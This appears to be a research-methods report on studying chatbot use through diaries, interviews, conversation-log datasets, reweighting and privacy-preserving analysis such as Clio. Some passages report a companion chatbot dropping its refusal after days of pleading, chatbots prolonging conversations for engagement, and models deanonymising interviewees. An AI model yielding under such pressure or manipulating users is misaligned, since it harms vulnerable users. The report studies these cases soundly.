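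Outside researchers can reuse their prompts and codebook on each new model. At the Gemini 4 Argon price, running 10,000 prompts would cost about $140, assuming 1,000 tokens in and 500 out for each, and not counting labelling or any charge for reasoning. A second round of diaries or interviews, however, takes about as much time and money as the first.

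## Following people over weeks with diaries, interviews and observation

To learn whether someone believed a chatbot's reply, acted on it or gave something up because of it, researchers have to ask or watch.

### Running a diary study

Recruitment largely determines whose problems a study can find. *More than Decision Support*, the study of patients, advertised on Chinese social media for people who had a current health problem, expected several medical visits within a month and had used a chatbot before. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sought US adults who already turned to chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, because the researchers did not want to introduce anyone to a habit that might do harm. They also screened out people in acute distress, which protected participants but excluded the people for whom a chatbot's failures may matter most.

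The next step is an opening session, which the patients attended online three days before the diary began. The researchers went through every question so that everyone understood it the same way. They also gave the patients examples of suitable questions for a chatbot and a list of available apps.

The researchers then have to decide when participants should write entries. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people who regularly switched between AI models to write one after every use. Entries written straight after a conversation can be precise, but heavy users tire of writing them. The participants submitted 129 entries in four days, about three a day each. One of them said he spent more than $10 a day on AI models, so the diaries probably missed many uses.

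A daily entry is less of a burden. The patients wrote one each day for four weeks and entered "No consultation today" if they had nothing to report, so the researchers could tell a day without use from a forgotten entry.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied young adults' relationships with AI companions, some of which had lasted more than a year. Participants had a week to look back and pick out key moments, such as the start of the relationship or a tense conversation. This method covers events from before the study, but participants choose which moments to show, and their memories of them may have changed.

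Most of the questions in the sample form below come from the patient study and from Pyo and colleagues. The form adds questions about things left undone and about earlier entries, because people notice some failures only days later.

| Question | Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| When did the conversation take place? | Date and time; the form also records when the entry arrives | Shows which entries rely on older memories |
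| Which app and model did you use? | List, plus the version if the app displays it | Ties a failure to a product |
| What did you want, and why did you ask an assistant? | One or two sentences | Gives a standard for judging the reply |
| Can you attach the conversation? | Link or screenshots with private details blacked out; optional | Lets someone else check the account |
| How satisfied are you, and why? | 0 to 10, and a sentence | Picks out episodes for the interview |
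| Did anything seem wrong or contradictory? How did you notice? | Text or voice | Collects failures that nobody has listed |
| What did you do next? | Followed the advice, checked it, asked a person, dropped the task, other | Records the consequence |
| Did you decide not to do something because of the conversation? | Text or voice | Finds appointments, medicines or tasks given up |
| Has anything since changed your view of an earlier entry? | Yes or no, with the date of that entry | Catches failures that appear late |

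The attached conversation matters because a diary records only the failures its writer notices. In the patient study, people who knew less about AI seemed less alert to errors, and the researchers suspect this made them more satisfied. A doctor reading the chats might have found mistakes the patients missed. But the team analysed the diaries and interviews without examining the chats closely, so the study could not measure how much of the advice was wrong.

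People may hesitate to share intimate conversations, so Chen and Hiniker interviewed participants to build trust before asking for screenshots. Of the 16 participants, 12 agreed to keep the diary and another shared a full log instead.

The interview usually comes at the end. In the patient study, interviewers asked about unclear entries and important decisions. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to work without an assistant for four days, and in the interview asked them to say honestly whether they had used one anyway.

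Several researchers usually label part of the material independently, discuss their differences and agree on a codebook for the rest. They should also compare what a person said about the same episode at different times. One patient with a perforated eardrum complained in her first entry that a chatbot had made her condition "sound so serious" by mentioning damage to the cranial nerves. In her third, she wrote that she had gone straight to hospital for an examination because of this warning. Researchers would probably label the episode as needless alarm if they read only the first entry, and as a useful warning if they read only the third.

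### How diaries go wrong

People can forget even important parts of how they came to use a chatbot. One participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study could not remember how they had started confiding in a chatbot, and only realised they were doing so when a conversation upset them.

People also leave things out of their accounts. According to *Configuration Work* (2025), much use of language models at work happens without managers' approval, and many workers hide it or play it down when asked. The researchers propose a studio where workers help investigate their own use, starting with individual interviews about their working conditions. Promising workers that their employer will never see individual diary entries would probably help too.

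Taking part can change the behaviour under study. The patients earned money for each day they consulted a chatbot or a clinician, on top of a payment for completing the study, so they had a reason to consult one. The researchers' list of eleven apps may also have prompted some of them to try more. One patient had rarely used a chatbot before she joined, but by her 25th entry she was comparing it to an old friend. Her attachment may be real, but the study probably helped to start it. Vecchione and colleagues avoided this by recruiting existing users, though they acknowledge that keeping a diary may have drawn people's attention to their habits.

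A quota can distort the record as well. Oh and colleagues told participants to write an entry whenever they felt the urge to use an assistant, and at least five a day. Ten people wrote 200 entries over four days, an average of exactly five per person per day. That average probably reflects the quota more than how often people missed their assistant.

Finally, people drop out. Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues (2024), in *If the Machine Is As Good As Me*, required entries on at least seven of ten weekdays, and 21 of their 23 young professionals did so. Longer and more personal studies retain fewer participants. Some of the ten patients excluded for thin entries may have written little because they found the chatbot useless. A short interview with everyone who leaves would show whether the remaining diaries come mainly from enthusiasts.

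### Acting on medical advice

Of the patients' 587 entries, 478 concerned only chatbots, 29 only clinicians and 80 both. The patients liked much about the chatbots, and 18 said one had helped them describe their symptoms. But one woman with knee pain complained that hers could not remember what she had asked the day before and often contradicted its earlier advice. The first problem is a fault of the product, which did not carry the conversation over. The contradictions may have the same cause, or the model may give unstable advice. Putting her questions to the chatbot again, with and without the earlier conversation, would help show which explanation is right.

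The diaries also recorded what participants did with the chatbot's advice. A doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy to a woman with vaginitis. The chatbot told her that one seven-day round was enough and that more could damage the tissue, so she decided to stop after one. She later raised this with the doctor, who agreed that it was a reasonable option. A researcher who read only the chat log would not see the doctor's agreement and might conclude that the chatbot had overruled the doctor.

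One of Chen and Hiniker's participants made a riskier decision. He said he stopped both his anxiety medication and his therapy after his companion helped him manage exam stress, partly by suggesting physical activities, and he considered this a success. Another participant said her companion had made her take her medication more regularly. Logs might contain much the same encouragement in both cases, with no record that one person stopped treatment and the other kept to it. The first user decided to stop himself, and whether the model misbehaved depends on what it said about the medication, which he did not report.

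A clinician who was at the appointment can recognise and report errors that look normal in the written notes, such as a wrong dose. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examined comments that clinicians typed into AI scribes, apps that listen to an appointment and write the notes. Medication problems, including wrong doses and invented details, made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments. Clinicians also reported notes that listed conditions the patient did not have. The 18.5% is a share of comments, so it doesn't show how often notes contain errors.

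Some of these errors come from the model, but a model that writes better will not fix every bad note. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025), a study of notes for children's occupational therapists, traces the problems it found to a poor fit between the tool and how the clinic works.

### Confidants and companions

Vecchione and colleagues followed 18 people over six months, with interviews, focus groups and a four-week diary that eight of them kept. Most had started using a chatbot for practical tasks and gradually moved on to personal matters. The diaries recorded sessions lasting from 15 minutes to four hours, sometimes with the chatbot open in the background while the person cooked or worked.

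Several people said that the chatbot wouldn't let a conversation end. When one told it to stop asking questions, it still replied, saying that it would not bother them any more. Another said that its constant questions had made her "spiral worse" when she was distressed, and that talking to a human therapist had later resolved the problem. A chat log would contain the questions but not the therapy, and her long conversation might even have counted as a sign of satisfaction in usage figures.

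The endless questions come from the model, and the product's instructions may encourage them. Vecchione and colleagues go further and attribute the questions to companies' interest in keeping people engaged. Some participants suspected the same, but users cannot observe why a company trained a model as it did. Internal documents or experiments would be better evidence.

A change to the product caused a different kind of harm. One man had spent months building a romantic persona in ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he felt the company had "lobotomized" her. He tried to recreate her on another platform but got a poor copy. ChatGPT's logs would include her new refusals but not his attempt to rebuild her elsewhere.

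Chen and Hiniker heard similar complaints in their 16 interviews, which lasted 66 minutes on average. One man stopped confiding in his companion because it kept losing track of what he had told it. A woman found that part of her DeepSeek conversation had disappeared, and she later learned that the company might never restore it. Seven of the 16 had broken up with a companion, and five of them went back.

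The same woman said that when she first declared her love, the chatbot turned her down and told her to love someone in the real world. She pleaded for three or four days, telling it that the refusals hurt, until it agreed to be with her. The refusals suggest that the developer did not want the model to take on this role, so giving in looks like misalignment. The model would have passed a test that ended after the first refusal, but researchers could see the change in a log if they read the whole exchange.

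The interviews also revealed beliefs that affected behaviour offline. One man, cycling home in tears, thought he heard something and wondered whether his companion had come into the real world to find him. He pulled over and searched for a long time. He was one of four participants who wondered or firmly believed that the relationship could continue outside the digital world, in this life or after death. Chat logs would not have recorded his search, but they would be needed to show whether the companion had encouraged his belief. The interviews alone therefore cannot establish how far the model was responsible.

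### Workers with and without their assistants

Oh and colleagues' study is a field study only in a loose sense, because the researchers took the assistant away for four days. Logs from that period would have been almost empty, but the diaries show what people did instead. Some put tasks off until the ban ended. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided they didn't have to be perfect. Others hesitated to ask colleagues for help because they feared being a burden, though two who did ask found people more helpful than the assistant.

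A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Several participants felt that work done without help was more truly their own. All ten said using language models had held back their skills, but the researchers did not test those skills. Four difficult days without the models also don't prove a loss of ability, since anyone who loses a familiar tool works more slowly at first. These findings concern users and their workplaces, and they show no sign of misalignment because the assistants had done what people asked.

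Participants in the study by Pyo and colleagues relied on several assistants, partly to check one against another. A designer would take an answer from ChatGPT, ask Gemini to find supporting evidence, and then ask ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. Each company's log would contain only part of this exchange. If Gemini had exposed a mistake and the designer had not gone back to ChatGPT, ChatGPT's log would show a conversation that ended without complaint.

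Three of the ten participants sometimes blamed themselves for bad answers. One said that someone who writes a lazy prompt and is then dissatisfied is like a bad driver who blames the car. He may well be right in some cases, but people who think this way are unlikely to report a fault in the model. Searching logs for complaints will therefore miss some failures, so interviewers should ask to see the answers that people blamed on their own prompts.

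An observer can notice changes that workers don't think to mention. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, carried out an eight-month ethnography, described by Laura Counts for the university, at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They observed and interviewed staff from engineering, product, design, research and operations. According to Gizmodo, the company provided AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

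Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and extended work into more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Information Age reports that product managers began writing code. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' own description of people who wrote code by hand while an AI produced another version, or ran several agents at once. They also revived tasks they had long put off, because AI could deal with them in the background. They did this partly because they felt they had a "partner" to help them get through their work.

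The company's logs might have shown more prompts and later hours, but not which tasks used to be someone else's job or that people had taken them on unasked. The assistants again seem to have done what people wanted, so the finding is mainly about users and the company's working habits. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the extra work AI caused.

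Researchers can also observe the people who build an assistant. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher spent 12 weeks as a member of a development team, attending its meetings and tracing how developers and teaching experts decided what counted as good performance. Such access could help explain why a team never tested for a failure that users later encountered.

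### What such small samples can establish

In their abstract, Chen and Hiniker report that 25% of their 16 participants thought a companion might transcend the digital world. The participants were not a random sample, because the researchers recruited them in online communities about AI companions and by writing to people who had already told their stories in public. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 52%. Such studies also cannot show that a chatbot caused a change in someone's life.

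One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and often how it happens. For example, after reading the woman's account of DeepSeek, a researcher can add "drops a refusal after repeated pleading" to a codebook and count how often it occurs in a large set of logs. A case is stronger evidence if it includes the chat itself, not just the person's memory of it.

A finding is also more credible when separate studies agree on it. Patients in China, people seeking emotional support in the United States and young adults with AI companions all described distress or frustration when an assistant forgot them or changed. The three teams recruited separately and their participants used different apps, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to one product or group, though its prevalence is unknown.

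Researchers often stop recruiting when further interviews add nothing new. Kobiella and colleagues ended their preliminary interviews after ten people, when no further uses of language models came up. That is a reasonable way to find the common uses within a group of similar people, but researchers can learn little from it about rare failures or other kinds of people. The patients' average age was 25, and all but two had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Pyo and colleagues' participants were all in their twenties. Older people, or those less at ease with technology, may run into failures that don't appear in these diaries.

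## Obtaining conversation logs and working out whom they represent

Every collection of conversation logs leaves out some users, and which ones depends on how researchers obtained the logs. Outside researchers can offer free access to a chatbot, run a site where visitors compare models, collect conversations that users have shared through public links, or ask users for their chat histories. AI companies can study conversations on their own products.

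### Free access and model-comparison sites

WildChat gave users free access to ChatGPT's models through a separate chatbot service. Its first large release contains 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A later release continues to July 2025 and contains about 4.7 million conversations.

Everyone using the service had been told that others would see their conversations, which probably kept out some confidential work and personal problems. Free access also influenced who used the service. It appeals most to people who don't want to pay for a model, or who want to try something they would rather not do in their own account. Professionals with a paid subscription had little reason to use the service.

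Researchers can recognise returning users in WildChat, but there are few of them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) counted 2.6 million users in the later release, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of these heavy users averaged 418 conversations each. If the sample is typical, the heavy users made up 0.03% of all users and supplied about 7% of all conversations.

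Treating conversations as independent can be badly misleading when many come from the same users. *RAW* (2026), a study of how chatbots' refusals affect users, reports that 76% of the conversations in one WildChat group came from repeat users. Accounting for this repetition made the standard error 6.55 times as large.

Researchers can't make such a correction with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million conversations with 25 models. The conversations took place between April and August 2023 on a public demonstration site, where visitors picked a model from a list and could adjust how random its replies were. As *RAW* notes, the published data include neither dates nor user identifiers, so a researcher can't follow anyone over time or tell whether similar prompts came from one person or many.

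Many visitors to such a site want to see what the models can do. A riddle meant to catch a model out is closer to an amateur benchmark question than to ordinary use, so a field study should try to separate such tests from ordinary conversations. The French Ministry of Culture's compar:IA is a newer site of the same type. In *How French People Use AI in Everyday Life*, De Dampierre (2025) used its conversations to study everyday use in French.

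Researchers often narrow these collections further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* started with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, dropped immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. These exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary tasks, but the results don't cover people who wrote in other languages or used the chatbot for sex or provocation.

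### Links that users made public

Most chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for addresses in the format of these links. They gathered 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. *sharetrawl*, a newer collection of this type, has about 244,000.

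People in ShareChat used the real products, with features such as web sources and visible reasoning that the research services lacked. Their conversations average 4.62 turns (a turn is one message and its reply), compared with 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. But ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the collection, and Claude for only 946 conversations. ShareChat has no user identifiers for most platforms, so it is no better than LMSYS-Chat-1M for following one person across conversations.

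Yan and colleagues present ShareChat as free of the observer effect, the tendency of people to behave better when they know someone is watching. Most users probably wrote without an audience in mind, though some may have staged conversations to post them. Choosing what to publish introduces a different bias. People rarely post conversations about private matters like their debts or routine requests like asking for a synonym, and funny or alarming replies are more likely to be shared. The failure rate in shared links could therefore be much higher or lower than in ordinary use.

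A comparison of toxic content suggests that this choice matters more than being watched. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. If the observer effect were the main influence, WildChat's users, who knew about the sharing, should have written the least toxic content. More likely, free access attracted people who wanted to write toxic messages, while ShareChat's users chose not to share theirs. The collections also differ in dates, languages and models. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both ShareChat and WildChat, warns that any contrast between them reflects several such differences at once.

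### Donated histories

ChatGPT users can ask OpenAI for a copy of their past conversations, which European data protection law gives them a right to obtain. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to request and donate their histories. Each donor received $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey, with up to $5 more for optional files. The payments totaled at most $3,600 for 138,231 conversations.

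The donors had written most of these conversations before they heard of the study, so they weren't writing for a researcher. They also handed over their whole histories. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) relies on a weaker form of donation, in which users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI chose which transcripts to share. Even when a study asks for a full export, people could delete embarrassing conversations first or decline to take part.

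The sample is far from a cross-section of users. Of the 300 donors, 61% were men, only four were 65 or older, and all lived in the United States or one of four European countries. Donors had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded people who tried ChatGPT and gave it up, perhaps because it had not worked well for them.

However, these histories can show how one person's use changes. Suppose companionship makes up 5% of the messages in a pooled collection in two successive years. Every user might send 5% of their messages for companionship, or 5% of users might use the chatbot for nothing else. The people seeking companionship might be the same in both years, or they might be a new group. Researchers studying emotional dependence need to distinguish these cases, and they can't do so with a collection in which 95% of users appear once.

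Karnam and colleagues' donors were active for an average of 714 days, compared with 333 for WildChat's heavy users. Over time, the donors discussed a wider range of subjects with ChatGPT. Between the early GPT-3.5 period and GPT-4o, health topics rose by 33% and mental health topics by 19%. More donors began treating it as a companion, and those conversations grew longer. By mid-2025, most donors had revealed personal data, and the kinds of data had become more varied.

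The chatbot also changed, and the rate at which it presented itself as humanlike doubled over the period. The share of conversations in which the donor followed at least one of its suggestions about where to take the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after GPT-4o's release. This rise may reflect changes in the product as much as in the donors, because people have more suggestions to accept when a model offers more of them or when conversations are longer. Across the whole period, ChatGPT made a suggestion in 42.9% of turns, and donors followed it in a little under half of those.

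Some of the apparent growth may come from who donated. People who stayed with ChatGPT for years probably found more uses for it. And since 714 days is well short of the three years the data cover, many donors must have joined after the start, so a trend across the group partly reflects who had joined by each point. Comparing each donor's early months with their later ones removes the effect of donors joining at different times, but not the bias toward people who kept using ChatGPT.

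Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a much larger panel of 73,852 people in the United States, who shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults, or about 52 each, so the panel seems to include many lighter users. About one conversation in ten was mainly about health, close to the 10.1% among Karnam and colleagues' donors. The two groups were recruited separately, but both consist of people willing to show researchers their conversations.

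Willingness to share logs matters even more when they come from people who report harm, such as the 19 users whom Moore and colleagues studied. Researchers can use those logs to see how a failure develops, but not how many users it affects.

### What company logs leave out

Companies avoid most of the recruitment problem because they already have users. Those users may have accepted terms that allow research, but they are unlikely to think about the terms while typing. Companies can also link a user's conversations through their account.

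A company's published study rarely covers all its users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* excludes business and education customers, developers using the API, people who weren't logged in, under-18s, people who had opted out of training, and holders of deleted or banned accounts. Several of these exclusions have good privacy and legal reasons, but they would remove the most relevant users from a study of harm to teenagers or of how models respond to persistent misuse.

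One company's users also cannot represent another's. Fortune (2025) reported that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but 36% of Claude's use. The share of English varies too, from about a third of queries in Google's 2026 study of AI use to 46% of the first large WildChat release and a clear majority of ShareChat.

Outsiders who gain access usually see much less than the company does. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), academics worked with Anthropic to study 249,834 randomly sampled Claude conversations. They received only descriptions and counts for groups of similar conversations, so they couldn't follow an individual user or read an unusual conversation. Anthropic had first removed the conversations that broke its usage policies. These were fewer than 5% of the total, but some kinds of failure may be concentrated in them. In 2026 Anthropic also let three outside groups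 use its logs to study their own questions, through a tool that protects users' privacy.

### The AI Observatory and the work filter

In August 2026 a team led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, presented the AI Observatory, an attempt to describe AI use without relying on AI companies. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that it combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The conversations contain 85,633 turns and involve about 5,000 users and 52 models.

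The team applied the selection method from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work, to this collection. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), which summarises Guo's article, the method would have removed 48% of the conversations. Harassment or hate appeared in 27.5% of the removed conversations, compared with 5.66% in "Anthropic's analysis". Sexual content appeared in 16.7%, compared with 2.4%, and health and relationships in 44.2%, compared with 31.2%.

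The phrase "Anthropic's analysis" could mean the conversations that the filter kept or Anthropic's own data. If it means the kept conversations, the filter removed about 87% of the sexual conversations in the collection and 82% of those with harassment or hate. Someone looking for failures in sexual roleplay in the filtered data would then have very few conversations to study.

Anthropic had a sound reason for the filter. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, matches conversations to the tasks listed in a US government database of occupations to learn which parts of the economy use AI. A conversation about a quarrel with a partner doesn't help answer that question. Anthropic told Guo that its reports address the specific questions its teams are studying. Its January 2026 report also counts personal and educational use separately, and classes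 46% of consumer use as work. A report about work, however, doesn't describe everything people do with Claude.

The 48% also depends on which conversations the Observatory contains. Its sources overrepresent people who were trying out free models or posting conversations for others to see, and probably underrepresent paying professionals. The same filter might remove less from Claude's traffic, which includes a lot of coding, and more from ChatGPT's, where non-work messages had reached 73% of consumer use by mid-2025, according to Harvard's summary of OpenAI's study. Donors may also have held back sensitive conversations, which would then be underrepresented.

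The Observatory's comparisons between models have a similar weakness. For example, its researchers found more misinformation in conversations with Grok, but one of the seven datasets consists of Grok conversations that users had shared publicly. Their finding that small talk in WildChat increased between 2023 and 2025 could likewise reflect new visitors. Karnam and colleagues' data make growing use of chatbots for companionship a more plausible explanation, since they saw a similar trend among people whose histories they could follow.

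David Deming, who helped write OpenAI's study, read the usage research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that the results agree far more than they differ. This agreement is somewhat reassuring about the findings on common uses, which a researcher needs for the next step.

### Reweighting a sample to a known mix

If a sample has too much of one use and too little of another, researchers can correct the balance, provided they know the true mix. They sort the sample into groups and give each conversation or message in a group the weight

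share of the group in real use / share of the group in the sample

The table applies this to ShareChat's mix of requests. The target is ChatGPT's mix in September 2026, which OpenAI published and Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The figure for seeking information is the "one in five" that Southern (2026) gives in *ChatGPT Data*. The failure rates are invented.

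| Kind of request | Share in ShareChat | Share in ChatGPT | Weight | Invented failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 8.4% | 28.1% | 3.35 | 4% |
| Seeking information | 39.6% | 20% | 0.51 | 1% |
| Writing | 10.1% | 21% | 2.08 | 2% |
| Everything else | 41.9% | 30.9% | 0.74 | 1% |

Without weights, the overall failure rate is 0.084 × 4% + 0.396 × 1% + 0.101 × 2% + 0.419 × 1%, or about 1.35%. With ChatGPT's shares in place of ShareChat's, it is 0.281 × 4% + 0.20 × 1% + 0.21 × 2% + 0.309 × 1%, or about 2.05%. The unweighted figure is a third too low because the sample has few requests for practical guidance, where this hypothetical model fails most often.

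The correction makes the estimate less precise because a few heavily weighted requests have a large influence on it. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, 10,000 weighted requests from this sample give about the same precision as 5,900 unweighted ones.

The mix of requests used as the weighting target also has to be accurate. Writing fell from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests in a little over two years, so weighting to an old mix can introduce a new error. OpenAI warns that its figures, which cover only individual plans and omit its coding tool Codex, probably underrepresent business and technical use, and a sample weighted to match them will do the same. The categories must also mean the same thing in both sources. That is doubtful here because Yan and colleagues sorted requests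 with a different model and placed 19% of them under "other or unknown".

A more serious problem is that weighting assumes the requests within each group resemble those in real use. ShareChat's requests for practical guidance come from people willing to publish them. Multiplying each by 3.35 gives more weight to questions about recipes and exercise plans, but it doesn't add the questions that people did not share, such as those about an abusive partner.

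Weighting cannot correct for a type of conversation that is missing from the sample, because there is nothing to weight. Suppose that conversations with teenagers make up 5% of real use and the sample has none. The failure rate among them could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the other 95% fail at the weighted rate of 2.05%, the overall rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 7%, and collecting more conversations with adults would not narrow that range. Researchers would have to obtain conversations with teenagers or limit their claim to adults.

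## Studying private conversations without exposing people

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and quarrels, and they often write about other people too. Researchers who collect conversation logs have to protect both the users and the people they mention, and removing names and contact details is not enough to do that.

### What remains after the names are gone

Public collections such as WildChat contain health conditions, email addresses and passport numbers, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). A program can find most email addresses by their format, but facts that identify someone only in combination are much harder to find. The participants in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) had agreed to let the researchers share their dialogues after anonymising them, but the researchers decided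 against it because they could not reliably mask details such as a promotion to assistant professor in 2018. That detail could apply to thousands of people, but combined with a subject and a city it might identify a single person.

Chat logs can also reveal things that users never state. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. They removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, for example as a single mother, and had a model guess each donor's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The country score may be too high, because the filter targeted self-descriptions and could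 have left place names in other messages. The model also misclassified half of the women as men, so profiles built from such logs will be wrong about some people.

A model with web search can sometimes identify people from anonymised conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic published anonymised transcripts of interviews that its AI interviewer had held with 1,250 professionals. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a model matched scientists' accounts of their projects to published papers and identified 6 of the 24 scientists who had mentioned specific projects. A similar attempt in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) named 9 of 33, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and were unsure of the true rate. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 transcripts and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

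Outsiders have no list of the real participants, so Wen and Li also wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The best models named the right person in 47 to 48% of them. They then masked all names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had solved, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. Most chatbot users would be harder to find, because the people behind these interviews had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own websites. However, high-confidence guesses from the six strongest models with web search were right 89 to 97% of the time. An attacker can therefore discard the less confident guesses and keep a short list of mostly correct names.

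### Consent, withdrawal and exposure

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* criticises the information given to Anthropic's interviewees for stressing the study's benefits and playing down the risk of re-identification. A consent form for conversation logs should say plainly that someone may recognise the participant even after researchers remove names. It should also say who will read the logs and whether a company's model will process them.

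Donors cannot consent on behalf of the people they write about. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that users disclose other people's details when they ask for help with an email, and confidential information when they paste in source code. Researchers usually cannot ask a donor's sister whether they may read about her divorce. They can let donors remove conversations before handing over a history, and they can delete passages about other people that the study doesn't need and keep the raw text out of public archives.

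Donors can withdraw their data only while the researchers can still find it. The researchers therefore need to give each donor's file a code, store the list matching codes to donors apart from the conversations, and set a date after which they can no longer remove someone from the results. Nobody can recall a public dataset once others have copied it, which is a good reason to publish counts and codebooks instead of transcripts.

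The legal standard for calling data anonymous can be demanding. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board: no combination of attributes is unique to one person, nobody can match the data to other information about a person, and the data doesn't support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. A long chat history will often fail all three even with the names removed.

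Conversations can also leak before any researcher receives them. In 2023, private conversations with Google's Bard, now Gemini, appeared in Google search results, and reports later traced this to the feature for sharing a chat. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see on a page. Researchers who give diary-study participants a list of apps should first check those apps for such leaks.

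Zaman and Garimella also mention logs that companies retain under court order. A researcher can promise to delete the study's copy of a conversation but can't control how long the company keeps its own.

### How Clio turns conversations into counts

Companies can avoid releasing text altogether by publishing only summaries of many conversations. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, which the company has renamed Anthropic Insights, works in five steps:

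1. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user wants help with. A small model reads each conversation in a sample and answers the question briefly, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts the answers into groups, or clusters.
3. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
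4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

In an example *Clio* gives from WildChat, a user wanted a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. That conversation went into a cluster titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", and an analyst would see only the cluster's title, description and number of conversations. In 2024, running the system on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

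To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic's researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. It got 84% right on a similar set about harmful or unethical subjects. The researchers had given Clio the list of subjects for the final sorting, so these figures measure how well it sorts conversations into known categories more than whether it would discover those categories. Staff who read real conversations found that about 3% did not clearly belong in their cluster. They also found that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out part of what the user had asked for, which matters for studying failures that develop over many turns.

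The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. An automated auditor judged that about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information. The figure fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the auditor found no private information in the final cluster descriptions. The auditor had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 separate test examples.

That result is encouraging, but 5,000 conversations would produce only 50 descriptions at 100 conversations per cluster, the size *Clio* assumes in its cost estimate. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no leak in 50 descriptions rules out only leak rates above about 6%.

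Anthropic also runs a version of Clio to catch people who break its rules. That version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. The company tells users this in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a page on its privacy site.

### Outside researchers and Claude's conversations

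Three outside groups used the research version in 2026: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May, but none saw any of the conversations. The two universities studied the Claude chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

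The partners wrote the questions and Anthropic ran them. Its contracts allowed it to review the results for user privacy, for information that could help people break its usage policies, for its own confidential information and for accuracy, but the partners could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and withheld or edited those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. The withheld or edited descriptions covered 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's.

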